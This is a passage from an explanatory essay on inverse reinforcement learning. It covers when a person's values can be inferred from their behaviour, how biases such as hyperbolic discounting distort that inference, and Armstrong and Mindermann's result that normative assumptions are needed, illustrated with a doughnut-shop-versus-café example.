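An observer can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one by watching the walk home in a changed environment, such as on days when the park is locked. With β at 1, a person with the true reward heads straight home about 65 percent of the time, since a wasted trip to the gate only delays them a little. A person with the shaped reward would almost never go home.

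Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward function, up to a constant added to all the rewards, which never affects behaviour. Each environment leaves one free number for every state, but the same reward function has to fit both, which gives one equation for every action in every state. If the environments differ enough, these equations leave only the constant undetermined. Two discount factors can replace two sets of transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when the observer can shape the reward differently in the two environments and still get identical rewards. Even when the method works, if the environments are very similar, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

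Earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, cited by Cao and colleagues, shows that if a person always acts optimally, observing them in several suitably chosen environments is enough to determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant and a change of scale. The scale remains unknown because perfect choices don't show how strong the person's preferences are.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) treats the two sources of data as two experts with the same reward function. This assumption is reasonable for two robots with the same programming. For human values, the observer needs either two people who want exactly the same things or one person whose reward function does not change between settings. The remedy therefore relies more on the premise than observation in a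 single environment does.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues consider a person whose task ends at a known time, with a known reward for where they finish. Because the reward after the last choice is known, that choice reveals how the immediate rewards of the available actions compare. Earlier choices then reveal how the rewards of different states compare, if the person can reach enough states in enough different ways.

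Another option is to know the reward of one action in every state beforehand. This is called an anchor action, and a natural candidate is doing nothing, with a reward of zero. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, and the anchor supplies it, so the formula above has a single solution. But behaviour in the original environment cannot show whether the anchor is right. If doing nothing is pleasant at home and miserable at the office, setting its reward to zero in both places distorts the other rewards, and the error only shows up when the environment changes.

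*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proposes letting the learner choose the environments in which it observes demonstrations. The algorithm cycles through a fixed list of environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is still weak. The paper proves that the worst regret across the list, meaning the reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

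They tested the idea on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different worth. A version that skipped the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. When an expert wanders aimlessly in such a maze, it shows that all the squares they can reach are worth the same to them. This is hard to learn from an expert who is heading for a goal.

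The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is. Even then, if a new environment depends on some aspect of the reward that no environment on the list reveals, the error remains however many demonstrations the learner collects. Villin and colleagues could easily generate mazes, and their expert was a program with a known reward. Nobody can put a person in a hundred different environments to see what they do, especially if these must include situations that only a powerful machine could bring about.

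### Other discount curves and unknown beliefs

All these results assume exponential discounting, with the same discount factor at every step. Skalse and Abate note extensive evidence that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, where a reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, for example to 1/2 after one step and 1/3 after two. This creates a new ambiguity, even for an observer who knows the exact discount curve.

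Two people can behave identically outside the doughnut shop even though they value the options differently. A doughnut is worth 1 to Anna, and the café is worth nothing. Ben gets 13 from a doughnut, or 24 in better health from the café, one step later. At the door, that delay halves the café's value to 12, so Ben prefers the doughnut by 1, just as Anna does. One step earlier, at the office, Anna still prefers the doughnut, but Ben values it at 6.5 and the café at 8, so he prefers the café. A machine that books dinner from the office should therefore treat them differently, but it could not learn this by watching them at the shop door, no matter how many evenings it did so. Ben's preference could not reverse like this under exponential discounting, because extra delay would shrink the value of both options by the same factor.

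The results also assume that the observer knows what the person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops this assumption, but makes the rest of the problem easier by letting the observer see the agent's rewards directly. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly what each treatment does to its current patients. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done so far, but the better treatment for the new patients is different under each model. The observer can therefore only tell that the AI's preference for one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

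Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can use past behaviour to rule out a decision in new circumstances of this kind. The condition is easier to meet when those circumstances were already common in the observations. Their proof assumes that the agent has some causal model and chooses what is best according to it, so it would also apply to a person who did the same.

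## What happens when people's mistakes are systematic?

Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes, which average out over a long enough record of behaviour. But psychologists and behavioural economists have for decades documented mistakes that consistently go in one direction. When people make these mistakes, a longer record makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer about what they value.

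Suppose the person walking home values doughnuts at 6 and the café meal at 10. The benefit of the doughnuts arrives at the shop, and the benefit of the meal arrives one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the delay in steps. Three steps before the shop, doughnuts are worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café meal 10/5 = 2, so the person sets out for the café. At the shop door, doughnuts are worth 6 and the café meal 10/2 = 5, so the person goes in for doughnuts.

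If choices at the door also vary at random, with a β of 1.39, this difference of 1 leads to doughnuts being chosen on eight evenings in ten. An observer who applies the Boltzmann formula with the correct β but ignores the short delay will conclude that doughnuts are worth 1 more than the café meal, when they are worth 4 less before discounting.

Ten evenings are enough to make the observer very confident. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that doughnuts are worth 1 more than the café meal or 1 less. Each doughnut evening multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by 4, and each café evening divides them by 4. After eight doughnut evenings and two café evenings, the odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, that doughnuts are worth more.

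Hyperbolic discounting is a bias that consistently skews how someone weighs their options. But the same ten evenings could have other causes. The person might falsely believe that the café closes at six. They might plan so few steps ahead that they never consider the café. Or they might have made no mistake, because on those eight evenings they could see that the café was full, and the observer's record only lists where they ate. A machine that assumed random slips would bring doughnuts to all four of these people. A helpful machine would book a table in advance for the tempted person, correct the misinformed one, remind the short-sighted one and leave the last one alone.

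### Reading temptation from a walk

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) introduced the example of the doughnut shop and the café in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to show how an algorithm could allow for temptation and false belief. Their model uses the Boltzmann formula but divides each future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Each place to eat gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

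Someone who discounts this way will change their mind, so the model also has to specify whether they expect to. A "Naive" planner expects to keep weighing the options as they do now, while a "Sophisticated" planner correctly predicts that they will give in when temptation is close. On a small street grid, Naive Alice takes the shortest path to the café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Sophisticated Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

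Alice's walk is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to where she started. The algorithm computes how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting, randomness and type of planning is, given her path. It infers that either her choices are very random or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop. If doughnuts are worth 6, the discount formula from the walk home puts the café's value above 7.5, because she preferred it from three steps away, and below 12, because she gave in at the door.

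False beliefs could also explain Beth's choice of route. Suppose a noodle shop on her long route is closed. She may have gone that way to avoid temptation, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. One walk isn't enough to tell which, so the algorithm keeps both as possible explanations.

In one example, the same person eats doughnuts on two walks and reaches the café on a third, by Beth's long route. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. If it doesn't allow for temptation, it infers that the person more likely prefers doughnuts, and it has to treat the detour as noise.

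Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café and then rated several explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, people who had not seen that evidence explained the paths in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the algorithm and the people, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. Finally, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café.

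That last figure is 27 people out of 50, which is compatible with an even split. It shows that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. But it cannot show that the café was the right answer, because the walker was a drawing and had no preferences.

Even a correct model of temptation may not reveal what a person values. An observer who knew the exact discount curve still couldn't tell Anna, who has no use for the café, from Ben, who would choose to go there if he decided from his office. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this is a general problem. When people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour usually contains too little information to identify which policy is best by their own values.

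### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases in a common framework. They started from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the Q of its best action:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biased planners.

| Part of the equation | What the biased planner does | Bias |
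|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Takes better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities P | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain | Illusion of control |
| Transition probabilities P | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward R | Feels losses more strongly than equal gains | Prospect bias |
| Adding present and future reward | Cares about the best moment instead of the total | Extremal bias |
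| Discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead or discounts too steeply | Myopia, hyperbolic discounting |

They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated people with each bias acted for up to 30 steps, and a Bayesian observer computed the exact probability of every candidate. The observer was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that learns nothing and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

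Observers who treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational did far worse than those who used the right model, and could even do worse than if they had made no inference. In the doughnut record, an observer who makes no inference keeps the two hypotheses equally likely, for a log loss of ln 2 = 0.69. After ten evenings, the Boltzmann observer puts the chance that the person values the café more at 1 in 4,097. The person does value it more, so the observer's log loss is 8.3.

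Chan and colleagues also found that 30 steps of biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than 30 steps of rational behaviour, provided that the observer knows the bias exactly. This was true of every bias except prospect bias, for at least one strength of the bias, although they had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Rational people with different values often do the same thing. In one grid, a rational walker always goes around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one is worth. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their path shows whether it is.

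The same effect appeared in a simulation of a car merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 expected with no information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged normally unless their reward function weighted speed heavily, in which case they went off the road to overtake. This mistake made the reward functions easier to infer, and the log loss fell to 0.69, about what an observer would score after narrowing four candidates to two.

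A roughly correct model of the bias often helped too. An observer who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one kind of myopia for another, usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. But learning more from biased people than from rational ones requires a precise model of the bias, which Chan and colleagues had because they had programmed the bias themselves.

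### Small errors in the model

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the same probability as the person does, and grows as the model gets worse at predicting the person.

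The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, and any model of how people's values lead to actions, there could be a person who matches the model almost perfectly and whose likeliest actions are the ones on record, but whose values are very far from the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by supposing that people with one particular set of values are hugely attracted to the exact actions on record, say turning the wheel by 12.3071 degrees, and not to anything slightly different. The attraction covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes which values the record is evidence for. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right.

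The encouraging result depends on an assumption called strong log-concavity. For any action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c as the values vary, so that it has a single peak. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred values is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the person, so improving the model lowers this limit.

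Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two mistakes, a false belief about how the world works and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds grow in proportion to the mistake, but they can be very loose. Suppose there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.99 while the observer assumes 0.98. The bound is then 200, which is loose enough to permit a model that gives the person's ordinary choices almost no probability.

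The experiments produced much better results than the bounds guaranteed. In three small grids, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too little about later rewards, and small errors in the model of their behaviour produced small errors in the inferred reward. The team also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tested observer models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred the pad's position.

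This is good evidence that improving a model can improve the inference. But the observer had to infer only one number, a fact about the game. Human values have many more dimensions, so more wrong explanations can fit the behaviour when the model is wrong.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which kinds of people each standard model can handle, given unlimited data. They counted a model as successful if the inferred reward function had the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

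The model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard. The Boltzmann model meets that standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. It meets the stronger standard only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the observer's only mistake is the value of β. Maximum causal entropy likewise meets the stronger standard only if the observer's sole mistake is the amount of randomness. The person outside the doughnut shop doesn't meet even the Boltzmann model's weaker condition, because they usually choose the option they value less.

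None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, apart from trivial exceptions. In 2023 Skalse and Abate thought this might partly reflect how strict their own standards were, since an assumed discount factor close to the real one would presumably lead to an inferred reward close to the real one.

In their 2024 study of sensitivity, Skalse and Abate showed that this need not be true. To measure how far apart two reward functions are, they first remove differences due to potential shaping or redistribution over next states, then rescale both functions to the same size. The remaining distance runs from 0, when the two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. With no restriction on the possible rewards, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance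 of about 0.5. For the discount factor, the cause is again potential shaping, which cancels out only if the observer has the discount factor right.

A tiny error in the observed policy can push the distance even higher, almost to 1, but this result is less serious than it sounds. If one person values doughnuts at 0.001 more than the café and another values them at 0.001 less, then with a β of 1 they choose doughnuts on 50.025 and 49.975 percent of evenings. A slight error in the record is enough to make one look like the other. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, but either would lose almost nothing if a machine mixed them up.

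The errors in the discount factor and the transition probabilities are harder to dismiss, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error. It treats a reward function as far from one with every reward doubled, even though the doubling changes no decision. It also treats a reward function whose rewards are all tiny as close to its exact opposite. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice, and never establish when log-concavity holds.

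The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hong and colleagues describe what tends to happen when the reward has a few well-chosen parameters. Skalse and Abate describe what can happen when the reward could be almost anything, and they accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might remove the worst cases, as long as the true one remains a candidate. That condition is easy to meet for a landing pad but much harder for human values, which were to be learned from behaviour because nobody could write them down.

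### Attention, foresight and missing records

More recent studies model particular limits on human thinking. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, consider drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. In their model, a driver picks a set of objects to think about, weighing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of keeping each object in mind. Habit also affects which objects the driver picks, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

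The team simulated a driver with this tendency on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice. They then fitted a standard IRL model to 100 of the driver's trips. They gave the model the driver's real rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor and the amount of randomness. It still couldn't reproduce the driving. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly used the first and sometimes never reached the goal.

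The log-policy reward would have matched how often the driver took each action in each position, but it would have described someone with odd tastes, when the driver hadn't noticed the ice.

Banerjee and colleagues could also recover the biases themselves. Using traffic scenes from real roads, they could estimate three of a driver's attentional habits from 80 short simulated trips, or about 12 minutes of driving. But they assumed that the observer already knew the driver's rewards, and all the drivers were computer programs. The method has yet to be tested on people or used to infer rewards and attention together.

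Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. On new episodes, its top prediction matched the pedestrians' actions 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.9 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 percent.

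Some of this gain comes from letting foresight vary within an episode. When the researchers kept the mix of planners fixed throughout each episode, accuracy was 61.7 percent for pedestrians and 67.5 percent for drivers. But a program that copied the participants, without using a reward function, did better than any of these methods, at 68.9 percent for pedestrians and 79.4 percent for drivers.

The effect on the inferred rewards was less clear. The rewards from the new method and the standard one had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the same method correlated only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 to 0.88. Prediction therefore improved a lot while the inferred rewards changed fairly modestly, and the better predictions don't show that the rewards changed in the right direction.

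Kim and colleagues checked their method against questionnaires. Pedestrians whose foresight varied less tended to be more anxious, but the correlation was only −0.30, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people had played. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when they came up behind another car, but that measure of change was poorly reproducible across training runs. These results are some evidence that the method detects real differences in how people plan, but they don't concern what people value.

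Sometimes behaviour looks mistaken only because the observer lacks information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard IRL method may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, when in fact they are always right.

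Benac and colleagues measure this problem. They fit one reward function to all the records, then look for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that a lot of relevant information could be missing. In a simulated navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden instruction and 2.7 with two independent ones. In a simulation of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

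They also applied the method to real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Ordinary IRL matched 63 percent of the clinicians' decisions when given everything on record, and the adjustments raised this to 89 percent. When the method was given only the time, the adjustments had to be more than twice as large.

The improvement to 89 percent is not evidence that the clinicians were right. The method assumes that they were close to optimal, and adjustments made separately for each patient would fit a bad decision as easily as a good one made for an unrecorded reason. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this. Whether a researcher attributes an unexplained decision to the doctor's error or to incomplete records depends on which source the researcher already trusted more.

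### Nobody has the answer key

In a simulation, researchers can compare the inferred reward function with the one they programmed, but they have no such reference for a real person. Chan and colleagues considered running their study on people and decided against it, partly for this reason. They could have asked participants to report their reward functions as well as supply their behaviour, but the reports might be biased too. Correcting them would require a model of how people misdescribe their values, and the experiment wouldn't show whether that model was wrong.

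Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. A simulation only shows that a method works on the biases its programmers thought of, while real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered. Setting people a task, as in Lunar Lander, provides a correct answer, but that answer is the goal the experimenter gave them. Evans and colleagues used human judges, which seems reasonable for choices about doughnuts, since most people know temptation from experience. They also listed finding an alternative as a priority for further work, and judges would be less useful for values that people find hard to recognise in each other.

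The easiest way to test a model is to check its predictions, but a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model that assumes this person values smoking could predict their behaviour very well. The same problem arises in the doughnut shop example, where a Boltzmann chooser who values doughnuts at 1 more than the café and a hyperbolic discounter who values them at 4 less both go into the shop on eight evenings out of ten.

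Better-chosen observations can distinguish these two people. If they have to book dinner from three steps away, the Boltzmann chooser still picks doughnuts four times out of five. The hyperbolic chooser now values the café 0.5 more than doughnuts, and with a β of 1.39 books it twice as often. A researcher could run this test on a real person and learn how they discount.

Suppose the person books the café while at the office, but goes in for doughnuts on reaching the doughnut shop's door. The hyperbolic model predicts both choices, but a machine still has to decide which one to help with. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the person's preferences, which favours the booking. That is a normative assumption, and someone else could favour the doughnuts or conclude that the person has no settled preference between the two.

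## Can an algorithm learn a person's values and mistakes together?

Programmers cannot model every human bias in advance. An appealing alternative is for a machine to learn both a person's values and their mistakes from their behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered an idealised version of this plan in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposed that the machine had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only had to find some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that such a table isn't enough to infer a person's preferences without further assumptions.

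### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer. It has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. A person who books the café and then eats doughnuts might therefore value good food, an early night or the closure of every restaurant in town, because some planner turns each of those values into exactly this behaviour.

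This ambiguity is worse than the one that arises when people act perfectly on their values. Watching such people in several environments is often enough to work out what they want. When the person's mistakes are also unknown, all the reward functions still fit, even though the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

A machine that cannot tell which reward function is right might try to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how well this can work. Whatever policy π the machine follows, there is a reward function R under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

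max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Suppose the machhas to bring the person either doughnuts or a café meal, and rewards run from −1 to 1. Its regret is at most 2, which happens if it brings the option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its worst-case expected regret is 1, and any other odds raise that figure. These are worst cases, and such values may be unlikely, but the person's behaviour cannot rule them out.

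### Planners that explain nothing

Most of the planners the theorem allows are absurd, and some of those are very simple. The table lists five pairs that all produce the same behaviour, in which the person books the café while at the office but goes in for doughnuts on reaching the door. The first pair describes the tempted person who discounts hyperbolically.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would do with these rewards |
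|---|---|---|
| Discounts hyperbolically and seeks the highest value | Café 10, doughnuts 6 | Get the person to the café |
| Follows this policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for booking the café at the office, 1 for going in at the door, 0 otherwise | Have the person book the café and then eat doughnuts |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of those two actions, 0 otherwise | Prevent the booking and keep the person out of the doughnut shop |
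| Discounts hyperbolically and seeks the lowest value | Café −10, doughnuts −6 | Keep the person away from both, especially the café |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the planner alone determines the behaviour and the reward function is empty. In the greedy pair, the reward function rewards whatever the person does, and the anti-greedy pair reverses both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both parts of any sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged, as the last row shows, because a person who is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite values behaves exactly like the original person. A machine that acted on the last row would do the most harm to the tempted person in the first row.

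### Why simple explanations don't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is called Occam's razor, and Kolmogorov complexity is one way to make it exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. An observer can give explanations with shorter programs a higher prior probability, for example by halving the probability for each extra bit.

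Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favouring simple pairs of planner and reward function does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns the simplest pair that fits the behaviour into a program for the policy. A little more code turns that program into the indifferent pair ("ignore the rewards and do this") or the greedy pair ("give 1 point for doing this"). If the simplest pair takes a million bits and all the extra code takes 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. A sensible pair and its reverse are also about equally simple, because reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs.

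The proofs assume a programming language in which these extra steps are short. Choosing a peculiar language would avoid this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some languages the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair would need an enormous program. But whoever designs such a language must already know which pair is sensible. In ordinary languages the steps are short, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

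Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an algorithm could still use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

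This shows only that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. The sensible pair could be just as simple, or slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is considerably more complex, but they call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one could probably program it directly into a machine.

One argument is that human biases are very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair of values and mistakes would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.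 In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A third argument is that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

Armstrong restated the case in a 2021 post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their full policy, so some of that information has to come from outside the policy. For example, the first row of the table implies that the person lost 4 points by going in for doughnuts, and the policy contains no such number.

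These arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex, which is a weaker claim than the conjecture. The shortest program for a long list of data can contain more than the list. For example, a short program for the movements of the planets would probably include the law of gravity. Similarly, if a brain combined a fixed reward function with a fixed set of biases, simulating both might be the shortest way to generate its behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be longer by a few lines of code. If they were 200 bits longer, a prior that halves with every extra bit would give them almost no probability.

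The reversed pair would still be a close rival, because a program that seeks the lowest value need not be longer than one that seeks the highest. It is also doubtful that brains are so neatly organised. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like "reproductive success", rather than what the person outside the doughnut shop values.

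### What a normative assumption adds

The gap is easy to see in the formula that a Bayesian observer would use. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

P(p) is the probability the observer assigns to each planner p before seeing any behaviour. The sum cannot be calculated until someone specifies P(p). Bayesian IRL specifies it by giving the Boltzmann planner a probability of 1. The observer cannot learn P(p) from the policy, because every planner and reward pair that fits the policy predicts the same behaviour.

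Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever fills this gap a "normative assumption", meaning an assumption about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that we cannot get from observation alone. One example is "people are at least weakly rational", which would exclude the bottom two rows of the table. Another is "anchoring is a bias". Favouring the café booking over the choice at the door is also a normative assumption, and two people who agree about everything the person will ever do could still disagree about which choice to favour.

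They compare their result to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot imply what ought to be the case without a further premise about what ought to be. Here the facts are about behaviour and the conclusion is about the person's reward function. The comparison is loose, because Hume was concerned with morality, and what a person values may itself be a fact about them. But a machine that acts on the inferred rewards will treat them as a standard for what should happen, and that step needs the extra premise.

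The result doesn't mean that nothing can be known about what people want. Armstrong complained in *Learning human preferences* (2020) that readers tended to see it as either irrelevant or radically sceptical. The practical questions are how many normative assumptions a machine needs and where they can come from.

### Other people's judgements, speech and the brain

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and they largely agree. Armstrong's 2019 post *Humans interpreting humans* gives the example of someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face. Almost everyone would conclude, without a brain scan, that this person is angry with you. People would also agree that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans.

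The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so when they agree about someone's preferences, they must be using shared assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people having similar mental machinery, which they use to understand both themselves and others. He proposes making this a normative assumption, so that one person's model of another counts as evidence about the other's preferences and rationality. This is probably the most natural assumption available, but people who share machinery may also share its errors, and Armstrong acknowledges that judgements differ between cultures and even within one person. The machine would also need those judgements in a form it could interpret.

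Asking the person does not solve the problem by itself, because speech is behaviour and a complete policy already includes everything they would say. If they would say "I wish I had gone to the café", then under the greedy pair they say it because saying it is rewarded. To treat the remark as a report of their preferences, the machine has to assume that they are sincere and know what they prefer. Armstrong makes the same point about psychology papers and novels. Without some idea of what a preference is, a machine could treat them as more behaviour to predict.

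In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a machine can learn roughly what "preference" and "bias" mean from a few labelled examples, then learn the rest from psychology papers. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories overlap too much for this to work. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The machine would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make serious mistakes elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because the examples wouldn't define the boundaries between the categories.

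A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both, any difference between them must come from bias. The person who eats doughnuts may approve of a plan to go to the café, and the mismatch would help the machine identify the temptation. This could reduce the number of assumptions the machine needs, but it would still have to assume that actions and approval reflect the same preferences, and decide which is less biased when they differ. Approval can be biased too, since someone might approve of the café mainly because it sounds respectable.

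Evidence about a person's reasoning can also distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. She makes the same call in both cases but reasons differently, so an observer who could read her reasoning would know what she wants.

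But the observer would have to know what the parts of the calculation mean. In the poker example, variable names like "player estimate" show what the parts mean, but neurons have no such labels. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* (2020), describes an observer who knows an agent's entire algorithm but not what its modules are for. The observer could label one module "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing the algorithm's structure. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, can narrow down the possible labels. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, suggests that brain scans could help by showing how the brain handles particular concepts.

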